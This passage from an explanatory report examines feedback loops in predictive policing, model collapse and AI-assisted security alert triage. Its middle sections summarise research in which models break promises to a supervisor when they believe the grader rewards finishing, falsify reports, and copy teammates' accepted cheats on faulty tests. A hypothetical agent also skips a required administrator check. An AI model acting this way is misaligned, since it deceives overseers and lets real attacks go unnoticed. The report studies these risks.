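Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data without changing the prediction software. If patrols go to area A 90% of the time and to area B 10% of the time, and the true incident rates are equal, 90% of all finds will come from A. The system should therefore discard each find from A with 90% probability and each find from B with 10% probability, so that the remaining finds reflect the true incident rates.

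An equivalent method keeps every find but weights it by 1 divided by the share of visits that the place received. Survey statisticians do the same when some people had a higher chance of entering a sample than others. Suppose the clinics get 20 of 100 shifts and the laboratories get 80:

| | Clinics | Laboratories | Clinics' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected finds | 2 | 8.8 | 18.5% |
| Finds ÷ share of shifts | 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 | 8.8 ÷ 0.8 = 11 | 47.6% |

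This discount applies only to incidents that the investigator found. Independent reports don't need it, because they don't depend on where the investigator looked. The record therefore has to show how each incident was discovered.

The simulated urns appeared to converge to the true shares with the correction. Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. The corrected predictions were very noisy but fluctuated around the right ratio, while the uncorrected ones swung widely and did not settle there.

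The correction is noisy because it gives more weight to finds from units that are rarely visited. If the clinics receive 1% of shifts, each find there counts 100 times, so one lucky night can change the whole allocation. If they receive no shifts, there are no finds to weight. The correction therefore fails for an agent that always sends the shift to the unit with the highest predicted rate, and PredPol did send officers to the areas at the top of its list. For the correction to work, an agent has to give every unit some chance of a visit and record that chance with the result.

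The correction also doesn't fix unequal reporting. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims, not crimes found by patrols. The models still predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims reported less. In the hospital, laboratory staff may have time to report odd behaviour on their computers while clinic staff are busy with patients. Ensign and colleagues say their remedy may not work once discovered and reported incidents no longer reflect the true rates.

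### Why a crisis makes the loop worse

A crisis is short, so chance has little time to even out. Suppose that both units have a rate of 10% and the agent starts with one recorded incident in each. Thirty nights produce about three finds. By then, the urn model gives a 50% chance that one unit holds four of the five records and would get 80% of the next shifts. The agent's data would then support a lopsided rota even though the units are identical.

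Nobody could learn the difference between 10% and 11% in a month. By the usual sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level requires nearly 15,000 shifts in each unit. An even split would be closer to the right answer than anything the agent could infer from a month of finds. But telling 10% from 30% takes only about 60 shifts in each unit, which a hospital could manage with several investigators a night.

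Shifts for random checks have to go to places where the agent expects to find little, and managers are least willing to pay for that in a crisis. An hour spent on random checks in the clinics can't be spent on a known intrusion in the laboratories. Cutting the checks is reasonable on any one night, but cutting them for weeks removes the only finds that could show the allocation is wrong.

Urgent reports may help less than they seem to, because people often report more when someone is there to take the report. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10% increase in police officers per head was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. Police conduct can also discourage people from reporting. Another study he cites estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after officers beat Frank Jude.

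In the overtime example, suppose reports have a weight of 10%, but staff make 90% of them only when an investigator is in the unit. Those reports then behave like finds. Independent reports have a weight of only 1%, and the clinics' long-run share falls from 37.6% to 9.0%, although the reporting system looks the same on paper.

### Staffing and dispatch systems in use

The best-documented staffing tool forecasts demand in the emergency departments of English hospitals. The UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks* counted 50 NHS organisations using it in December 2025, with 170 active users a month. Its data include past hospital admissions, temperature forecasts and the day of the week, and its developers retrain it constantly. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* reports that its forecasts,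 which look three weeks ahead and are broken down by age group, were about twice as accurate as those of a simple comparison model. Understanding Patient Data explains that managers can use the forecasts to plan staff rotas.

This tool retrains on data from the hospitals it advises, but the selection loop is probably weak. Patients arrive whether or not the hospital scheduled extra nurses, and the hospital counts them either way. Staffing could still have some effect on the data through admissions, since a ward with more staff and beds can admit more people. The tool also only gives managers a forecast and does not assign anyone's hours.

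A survey of 740 emergency-communications professionals found that 42% of US 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey, 2026, *Survey*). Respondents preferred to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Short-staffed centres already pass non-emergency calls to AI, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026). Because calls come from the public, they are closer to independent reports than to incidents that patrols find. A feedback loop could still form if a system rated a call as minor, no crew went, and the record then listed the call as minor.

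Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public (EMS1, *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure*, 2026). By September, city officials were considering whether to track ambulance waiting times (FireRescue1, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, 2026). Waiting times would show delays, but they would not show whether the system had misjudged a patient whom no ambulance crew examined.

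Dubai's police come closest to the urn model. *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (Ali, 2026) describes their system. Whether a loop forms there depends on how much of the data comes from the patrols.

Vakulov (2026) argues in *When AI Algorithms Decide Who Gets Hacked Next* that the attention route already operates in computer security. Networks that a model flags as high-risk produce more alerts, receive more analyst time and generate more labelled data, which reinforces the high-risk rating. Small organisations with little logging look safe because they produce few alerts. This mechanism matches the urn model, but Vakulov does not measure it.

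Published evidence does not establish a selection loop in any of these staffing, dispatch or security systems. To establish one, outsiders would need to know where staff went and what they found, but organisations rarely release both. When The Markup investigated PredPol's predictions for 38 police departments, only two of the departments provided any data on when officers had patrolled the predicted areas.

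## Language models trained on their own output

Patrols and rotas affect which incidents enter a record, but a language-model agent also writes much of the record itself. For every alert it closes, it reports what it searched for, what it found and why the activity looked harmless. Engineers can use these reports to fine-tune the next model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They can also have another model rate the reports and train the next model on the ratings, or leave the reports where other agents will read them.

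An agent's report runs to several hundred words. Besides the one-word verdict, it shows which searches the agent skips, which explanations it prefers and how sure it sounds. A model trained on these reports can pick up those habits even if every verdict is correct.

### Why rare cases disappear first

In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of generative models, each on the output of the one before, and found that the later models lost the rare cases in the original data. They called this model collapse, and *Nature* published the work in 2024. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) summarises the two causes they gave. A finite sample leaves out some low-probability cases, and a model with limited capacity can't reproduce the true pattern exactly.

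Sampling alone can cause the loss. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of rolling a fair die ten times without getting a 2, which happens about 16% of the time. If those ten results set the probabilities for the next die, no later die can roll a 2.

The same thing can happen to a rare attack. Suppose a SOC has 10,000 reports by human analysts, and one of them describes a backup-account intrusion. A model learns the proportions in these reports perfectly and generates 10,000 new ones, which replace the originals as training data for the next model. If a kind of report has k copies in one set, the chance that the next set contains none is about e^(−k). The table shows this process over several rounds.

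| Copies in the first 10,000 reports | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 5 rounds | Lost after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Most series lose the intrusion reports completely, but the few that keep them end up with about six, so the average over many repetitions stays at one. Sampling loss alone therefore does not shift the average up or down and would not count as bias.

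Text generators usually skew their output toward likely words. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that this over-represents common cases even if the underlying model is perfect. For example, a "temperature" setting of 0.5 squares each word's probability and rescales the results. If two words have probabilities of 99% and 1%, the model will then produce the rarer one only about once in 10,000 times. Taori and Hashimoto's generated sentences became more repetitive under beam search for a similar reason.

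In alert triage, real networks keep supplying new alerts, so retraining on old tickets does not make the alerts themselves less varied. Model collapse in the strict sense becomes a risk if engineers generate artificial attack reports because they have too few real ones. Engineers are most tempted to do this for the rarest attacks, which are also the most likely to disappear from the generated reports after a few rounds of training.

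### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that models can avoid collapse if generated data accumulates alongside the original data instead of replacing it.

A simple calculation helps to explain this. Suppose each round adds n records, and a model estimates an average from them. The random error from one sample has a variance of σ²/n. If each sample replaces the last, the errors add up, and after T samples the variance is

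T × σ²/n.

If the data accumulates, the i-th sample makes up only 1/i of the total, so it moves the estimate by only 1/i of its own error. The variance is then

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²) × σ²/n.

After ten samples, the variance is 10 times the original under replacement and 1.55 times the original under accumulation. Under accumulation, it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original.

This protection is weaker against systematic error. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that each model reports an attack rate one percentage point lower than the rate in its training data, and that no new human labels arrive. If each dataset replaces the last, the tenth model is 10 points too low. If equal batches accumulate, the error of the T-th model is

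1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T

points, which is 2.9 for the tenth model and 5.2 for the hundredth. The growth is slow, but this sum has no upper limit. Keeping the old tickets also preserves the original report of the intrusion, but its share of the archive falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 after ten batches if the models never generate another like it.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that, in a statistical model of language, training only on generated data always leads to collapse. For mixtures of real and generated data, they estimated the maximum amount of generated data that still lets a model avoid collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation works only under certain regularity conditions, and cites evidence that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse. A SOC that stores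 only the reports its model was confident about would be making such a biased selection.

Some published results sound much worse. *A Tale of Tails* cites an image generator that collapsed when researchers repeatedly retrained it on faces it had generated, even when these made up as little as 3% of the training data. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes a proof that 0.1% generated data can be enough to stop a model from improving.

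Part of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means, which came into dispute with Schaeffer and colleagues' *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025). According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), the critics argue that the severe results depend on strong assumptions and that the effect may be weaker in realistic training. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would have produced, whereas the term commonly describes a model that gets worse every round until it is useless. By the paper's definition, a model can improve every round and still count as collapsed. The 0.1% result is also about lost progress, so it doesn't contradict the finding that accumulation keeps models stable. For a SOC, it would mean a triage model that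 stops getting better at rare attacks without getting worse at them.

Recent work looks for more precise conditions for collapse. A November 2026 result on repeated Gaussian estimation gives a criterion for avoiding collapse even as the real data vanishes. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites that result and examines whether measurements on one generation can predict the loss of rare cases. *Screening Collapse* examines whether recursively generated labels can cause a program that chooses a model's inputs to remove relevant ones. In the hospital, years of closed alerts could make "new computer" look unrelated to attacks, and an automatic selection step might then drop it.

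### Growing bias in fluent text

Bias can grow before a model shows any obvious loss of quality. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 short biographies covering 28 professions. They then had the model complete each biography from its opening words and trained it further on the results. They repeated this for five rounds, testing after each round how well the model identified professions from human-written biographies.

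The gap between the model's success rates for men and for women, across all professions combined, grew from 13.2 to 19.4 percentage points. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. This is weak evidence of better quality, because the researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training text, which may have become more predictable.

A control model kept training on the human biographies. Its score on a broad exam fell from 42.1% to 34.6%, almost as much as the score of the model trained on its own text, which fell from 42.1% to 32.1%. But the control's gender gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points, so the generated text, rather than the repeated training, probably caused the growth in bias.

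The bias did not grow steadily in every version. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the combined gap rose to 18.8 points in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then, the gap for nurses had grown from 8.8 to 28.7 points, in women's favour, while the gap for professors had fallen from 21.7 to 4.2. A SOC's overall miss rate could similarly stay level while one kind of attack became much harder for the model to recognise. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, so its results are not enough to predict how large such a shift would be.

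Generated cases and inherited labels can also do damage together. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) studied sequences of classifiers and generators, with each classifier trained on its predecessor's labels and each generator on its predecessor's output. It found that these loops could reduce accuracy, fairness and minority representation even when the first dataset was unbiased. Combining the two loops on CelebA, a collection of face photos, reduced accuracy by 15% and removed the minority group from the data.

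Wyllie and colleagues reduced the harm by choosing training batches that included every combination of group and label. A SOC could similarly give known attacks extra weight. But this would not help with an intrusion that the archive labels as harmless, because the sampler would treat it as part of the majority class.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Removing suspect tickets may not remove the habits of the model that wrote the others. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that has no apparent connection with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

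1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than it did before.

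The original explanation is that the teacher and student start with the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output also moves it towards the teacher in other respects.

A system that trains on its own output usually meets this condition. Suppose the hospital's engineers find that their model closes backup-account alerts too readily. They return to the clean base model, delete every ticket that mentions backup accounts, and fine-tune on the old model's other reports. The new model might still pick up the tendency from those reports.

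In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained only on number sequences from this teacher answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another test, the teacher cheated at a computer chess task. A student trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

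In both tests, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which contain more information than the finished text. A ticket archive normally stores only the text. In another experiment in *Beyond Owls*, a new skill failed to transfer from text alone, but in a different one, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on the teacher's ordinary written answers.

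Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, wolves appeared in 50.4% of a student model's answers when the test used the same background instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test used none. The original model's rate was 8.9%. They also found that the effect vanished when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. However, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) both report the effect when all parameters are trained.

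Tang and colleagues also found that teacher and student need not share a base model, but the effect is much stronger when they do. When both were the same small model, 97% of students acquired a stronger preference than any control. Only 19% did when the two had different starting parameters and had been trained on their original data in different orders. Among the students that beat every control, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when the models were the same and 0.8 when they differed.

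This means that filtering an archive by topic does not reliably prevent the next model from inheriting a blind spot for rare attacks, especially if it has the same base. The experiments don't show how often this would happen in practice. The researchers planted the traits deliberately, and none concerned security alerts.

### When the reward is a grader's approval

In reinforcement learning, the scores usually come from an automated grader. If the score is only the grader's approval, training also rewards answers that exploit the grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader reads triage reports but can't search the logs, and it approves 90% of well-written closures and 70% of escalations, whether or not there was an attack. A well-written closure then has a higher expected score than an escalation, even when the triage model has found signs of an intruder.

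A model could learn a behaviour as a fixed habit, or it could learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act the same way whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour.

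The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs about its grader by fine-tuning two copies on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the work.

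They applied this test to early and late versions from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these versions differ from the o3 that the public used.

| Version | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
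| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on the belief that the grader would reward honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on style, such as single or double quotation marks. Its response to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed much less. The pattern was strong in some tests and uncertain in others. Højmark and colleagues also examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the grader's influence on this version was 86 points, compared with 33 on the unmodified model.

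A triage model with this tendency might investigate carefully when it predicts that its grader will penalise missed attacks, and close alerts quickly otherwise. The harm would be greatest when the grader can't recognise an attack, because a persuasive but wrong closure would earn full approval. The study covers a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and its authors warn that the invented documents may have had unintended side effects. It shows that this kind of training can produce reward-seeking, but not that any triage agent has this tendency.

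### Copying an accepted cheat

Behaviour can also spread between agents whose parameters never change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty visible test that every correct solution failed. Vaid instructed them not to write code that merely satisfied the tests, and to report any task they could not complete. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier work, in which an automatic check marked each entry "accepted" or "rejected".

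When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The word "accepted" accounted for part of this difference. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents also learned a working method from the cheat, which may explain why many still copied it after a rejection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

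The closest parallel in a SOC is an agent skipping a required check. Suppose the hospital's instructions require an agent to confirm with the administrator before it closes a backup-account alert. One agent closes an alert without asking, and the ticket system marks it "resolved". Other agents that read the ticket see the shortcut and its apparent approval. Since nearly all of these alerts are harmless, agents that skip the check almost always reach the right verdict, and nobody has an obvious reason to reject the shortcut until an intruder uses the account. By then many agents may have adopted it, and Vaid's audit result suggests that correcting the first ticket would only partly undo the damage.

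This parallel doesn't extend to attacks that an agent misses by mistake, because the agent has broken no rule and the experiments did not test whether honest mistakes spread. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

The effect also had limits within the experiments. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, versus 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where no entry carried an "accepted" mark, cheating spread from one planted cheater to 30% of agents within four rounds, or to 12% when honest agents gave warnings. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

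Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that resists cheating in one setting may not resist it in another.

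## How past verdicts and human approval feed an AI triage system

Some triage systems deliberately use a shared record to show an agent how similar alerts were resolved before it judges a new one. This usually helps, since a rule that has produced only noise all month will probably produce more tomorrow. But analysts may have closed those earlier alerts on the agent's advice, in which case the record contains some of the agent's own judgments, attributed to analysts. How much this distorts later verdicts depends on how independently people review each one.

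### Elastic's three agents

In 2026, Elastic, which sells search and security software, published an account of the AI triage in its own SOC. In the first version, the agents saw only the current alert and the logs around it. Their verdicts matched the analysts' about 60% of the time, and analysts stopped reading the AI's long summaries because triaging a case by hand was quicker.

The company kept the same model and gave it more context. For each alert, ordinary database queries now collect:

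- the investigation guide, a set of instructions from the engineers who wrote the detection rule
- details from the staff database, such as whether the person involved joined in the last 90 days or will leave in the next 90
- closed cases from the past 30 days in which the same rule raised the alert

Three agents then work in sequence. The Pattern Finder compares the new alert with the past cases and reports its findings, including the percentage of the last 50 that were false positives or benign. The L1 Investigation Agent reads that report, follows the investigation guide, searches the logs and reaches a verdict. The Summarizer turns the result into a short comment for the analyst, who must choose a closure reason when closing the case.

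Elastic instructs the Pattern Finder to treat the analyst's closure reason and written summary as the truth. The agent also receives the AI's past verdicts, so it can identify where analysts disagreed with them. After these changes, agreement between the AI and the analysts rose from 60% to 92%.

Elastic then added a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct" to its Slack channel. One click assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes, tags the case and closes it. Analysts now clear most alerts this way.

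### How an approved verdict can return as the truth

Elastic reports no drift from this arrangement, so the following analysis is based on its published design. Suppose the hospital in the running example uses the same system, and on Monday the agent judges the backup-account sign-in harmless. An analyst reads the summary, finds it plausible and presses the button, and the system records the closure as the analyst's decision.

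On Thursday the same account signs in from the same unfamiliar computer, and the Pattern Finder retrieves Monday's case. Its instructions are to link any earlier case with exactly the same activity and to accept the analyst's closure as true. The system therefore treats the AI's own verdict as a human judgement, without any retraining.

Engineers could separate one-click closures from the others, because the button tags each case and the system stores the AI's verdict in its own field. The published part of Elastic's prompt does not give one-click closures less weight. Elastic also measures correctness by comparing the AI's verdict with the analyst's closure reason, so each click counts as a correct verdict.

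The summary may encourage quick approval. Elastic instructs the Summarizer to write its opening lines for "an analyst who has 5 seconds" and to leave out hedging. The comment still shows a confidence percentage, and an analyst with more time can follow links to the searches.

Several parts of the design work against the feedback loop. The investigation guides come from engineers, not from past verdicts, and take priority over the agent's general instructions. The agent runs a new search of the logs for each alert. Analysts can mark a verdict as wrong and explain why, and if they skip that step, the required closure reason still shows the disagreement. A separate team tracks these disagreements on a dashboard. Cases leave the lookup after 30 days, so an error in a closure persists there only if later closures repeat it.

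All the corrections that Elastic describes reduce false alarms by making the AI less likely to classify an alert as an attack. In one, the AI flags a possible attack, the analyst chooses "false positive", and the agents can read the analyst's reasons the next time the rule raises an alert. In another, the Pattern Finder detects from past cases that the AI has been over-classifying alerts from a particular rule. To correct the AI in the other direction, an analyst would have to find an attack in a case that the AI had presented as harmless, which takes more work than dismissing a false alarm.

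### What a wrong history does to the next verdict

Suppose a rule raised 50 alerts last month. Five came from real attacks, but the SOC closed three of those as harmless, so the history shows an attack rate of 4% instead of 10%. A new alert arrives with evidence that is ten times likelier if the alert is an attack than if it is harmless. By Bayes' rule,

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before it × 10.

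With the true history, the evidence raises the odds from 5:45 to 50:45, a probability of 53%. With the recorded history, the same evidence raises them from 2:48 to 20:48, a probability of 29%. A system that escalates at 50% would escalate the alert in the first case and close it in the second.

The new closure then enters the history too. To follow this over several months, suppose the rule raises 50 alerts every month, five of them from attacks, and the system reads only the previous month's record. The evidence in the five attack alerts favours an attack by factors of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 40. Harmless alerts never look suspicious enough to escalate, and analysts approve every verdict. The first month starts with an accurate history.

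| Month | Attack rate in the history | Factor needed to escalate | Attacks caught (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 8% | 11.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6% | 15.7 | 2 |
| 4 | 4% | 24 | 1 |
| 5 | 2% | 49 | 0 |
| 6 | 0% | no factor is enough | 0 |

The system misses one faint attack in the first month, which makes it slightly less likely to escalate alerts in the second. By the fifth month, it catches nothing. The analysts and the AI agree 100% of the time.

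With these numbers, a few corrections make a large difference. If analysts find one missed attack a month, the record stays at its current level, even if it has already fallen to 4%. If they find two a month, it climbs from 4% back to 10% in three months.

The escalation threshold matters as well. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a standard formula that sets the threshold by the cost of each error:

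threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack).

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system should escalate any alert with at least a 1/11, or about 9%, probability of being an attack. The alert with a 29% probability would then reach an analyst despite the faulty history. In the monthly example, a 9% threshold catches all five attacks from the start and keeps the record accurate. But it also makes the queue much longer, because with a true attack rate of 10%, even an alert with no evidence either way would pass the threshold.

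A language model does not apply Bayes' rule to the percentage in its prompt, and Elastic has not published how strongly the history influences its agents. A clear finding in the logs might outweigh any number of past closures. The calculation is most relevant to alerts like the backup-account sign-in, where the logs may be inconclusive and the agent has to rely mainly on the history.

### CrowdStrike's expert reviewers

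In Elastic's system, past verdicts affect what the agents read. The security company CrowdStrike (2025) also uses them for training. Analysts in its managed security service use its triage agent, Charlotte AI, daily and score its decisions. Those scores become training data for later versions. The company warns that an agent's accuracy will drift without this correction.

According to CrowdStrike, the experts also record why they reached a decision, including which signals mattered and how they interpreted the attacker's intent. A written reason gives engineers more to check than a click does, and it can teach a model to look for evidence it had ignored. If the experts judge independently, this loop should reduce errors.

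CrowdStrike reports that Charlotte AI's triage is 98% accurate, which it defines in a footnote as the share of decisions that match those of its own analysts. The company does not specify whether the analysts decide before they see the agent's verdict, and their labels would be independent only if they did. If 5% of detections were real attacks, an agent with a 98% match could still disagree with the analysts on 40% of those attacks.

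As the agent takes over simple detections, CrowdStrike's analysts move to more valuable ones, and their decisions there are used in the next round of training. The company calls the result an "accuracy flywheel". This puts the analysts' effort where the agent most needs help. But an attack that the agent confidently mistakes for routine activity looks like a simple detection, so analysts would label few such attacks.

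CrowdStrike also suggests customers could make their detection rules more sensitive, because the agent can sort through the extra noise. More sensitive rules could reveal attacks that current ones miss. They would also make attacks a smaller share of all alerts and increase the number of closures that nobody reads.

### AACT and the limits of excluding a model's own verdicts

The security company Sophos has published much more detail about AACT, the system mentioned earlier that imitates analysts' decisions. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, explain that it assumes analysts will treat a new alert much as they treated similar ones. For each category of alert, it calculates

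investigation rate = alerts that analysts investigated ÷ alerts that analysts resolved

over the past day, week and 30 days. It does this for the customer concerned and across all customers, and it calculates similar rates for the accounts and computers named in the alert. A conventional classifier combines these rates with other facts, such as how long ago the category last appeared, and closes alerts with a low score. In tests, a customer's own investigation rate for the category had the most influence on the result.

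The counts update within five minutes, so an analyst's decision can affect the next alert. These counts are the history route in numerical form. To keep the model's own verdicts out of it, Turcotte and colleagues removed 728,834 automatic closures from the training data. They also send analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed, drawn from every category. This sample supplies new labels and a running estimate of missed alerts.

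Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Its false-negative rate, estimated from the sample, was 1.36%. All but two of the security events behind the missed alerts also raised other alerts, which AACT passed on to analysts. Both exceptions resulted from alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

Keeping a model's verdicts out of its training data therefore doesn't keep out human mistakes. Customers usually report a mislabelled alert, so its label is correct by the time engineers retrain the model, but the live counts have already used the wrong label. If an analyst wrongly dismisses the first alert from an intrusion, the one-day investigation rate falls while the intruder is active, and the next alerts score lower. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts' labels, or to verdicts that several analysts agree on.

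Removing the automatic closures also raises the share of alerts in the dataset that analysts had investigated, from 13% to 34%. A model trained on the remaining alerts will tend to overestimate how often an alert deserves investigation, which is a safer error in triage than underestimating it.

AACT's interface shows analysts a threat score from 0 to 10 with the main reasons for it, and the paper does not specify whether analysts see the score for sampled alerts. If they do, a low score could influence the labels used to test it and make the estimate of missed alerts less reliable.

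A separate test used a public dataset with known attacks, in which simulated analysts had labelled every past alert correctly. AACT closed 95% of the alerts and missed 9% of the malicious ones, while a simple rule that used only the category's past rate missed 12%. Correct past labels therefore don't prevent missed attacks. The 9% is not comparable with the 1.36% from live use, because the alerts and thresholds were different.

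### Learning to close from human closures

An agent can learn to miss more attacks even if people made all the past decisions. Chen and colleagues compared their system, which rebuilds an agent's written instructions from recent closures, with GEPA and ACE, two general-purpose methods of improving instructions. Each method learned from 100 past alerts about suspicious programs running on company computers. The researchers then tested the agents on 150 later alerts, including 60 that analysts had labelled as threats.

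| Source of the agent's instructions | Correct on all later alerts | Threats caught |
|---|---|---|
| None learned | 72.0% | 77.3% |
| GEPA | 73.0% | 49.0% |
| ACE | 75.3% | 58.0% |
| REFINE (Chen and colleagues) | 77.7% | 80.7% |

GEPA and ACE optimize for overall accuracy, and both made the agent slightly more accurate but much more likely to miss a threat. REFINE accepts new instructions only if they catch every threat among the past alerts. This rule guarantees nothing about future alerts. In the later result, the agent still missed about one threat in five.

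Analysts supplied the labels, so this was not a feedback loop, but it shows how easily an agent can learn a habit of closing alerts from a record in which closing was usually right. REFINE's rule also depends on the analysts' labels. If analysts wrongly closed an attack, the rule doesn't require the agent to catch it, and the agent's measured accuracy improves if it closes the attack too.

Chen and colleagues have a good reason to use only recent records, even though these contain the largest share of AI-influenced verdicts. An address that once needed escalating may be harmless because the company has since blocked it, and older examples would lead the agent to keep escalating it.

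### Whether reviewers correct the model or confirm it

All of these systems rely on people to notice the AI's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion over other evidence, can weaken that check. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, can weaken it too.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built a complete feedback loop in the laboratory. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it labelled 65% of new sets "sad".

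The classifier amplified the bias because the human labels were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with 3% of them switched to "sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they used random labels with the same slight bias toward "sad", it classified every set as sad. When the pictures didn't help it predict the label, it chose the more common one, like the model that labelled every health-care worker a nurse.

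A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased classifier. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could change their own. They changed 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed. In another group, where the second opinion came from a person, participants changed only 11%. Part of the difference came from the label, since people changed 17% when the researchers presented the AI's answers as another person's.

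The participants' first answers shifted too. Before they interacted with the AI, they chose "sad" for 49.9% of the sets. By the last block of trials, they had learned the AI's bias and chose "sad" for 61.4%, even though they always gave their first answer before seeing the AI's. An analyst who has read an agent's verdicts all week might likewise pick up its bias, even when judging an alert with the verdict hidden.

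In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the answer by 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. People believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large. Asking analysts whether an agent sways them may therefore reveal little.

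These tasks were quick and gave people no way to check an answer. A security analyst can take longer than half a second, search the logs and phone an administrator. Sad and happy faces were also equally common, whereas attacks are rare. The experiment shows that people can absorb an AI's bias, but the percentages may be quite different in a SOC.

### Annotators who stayed critical

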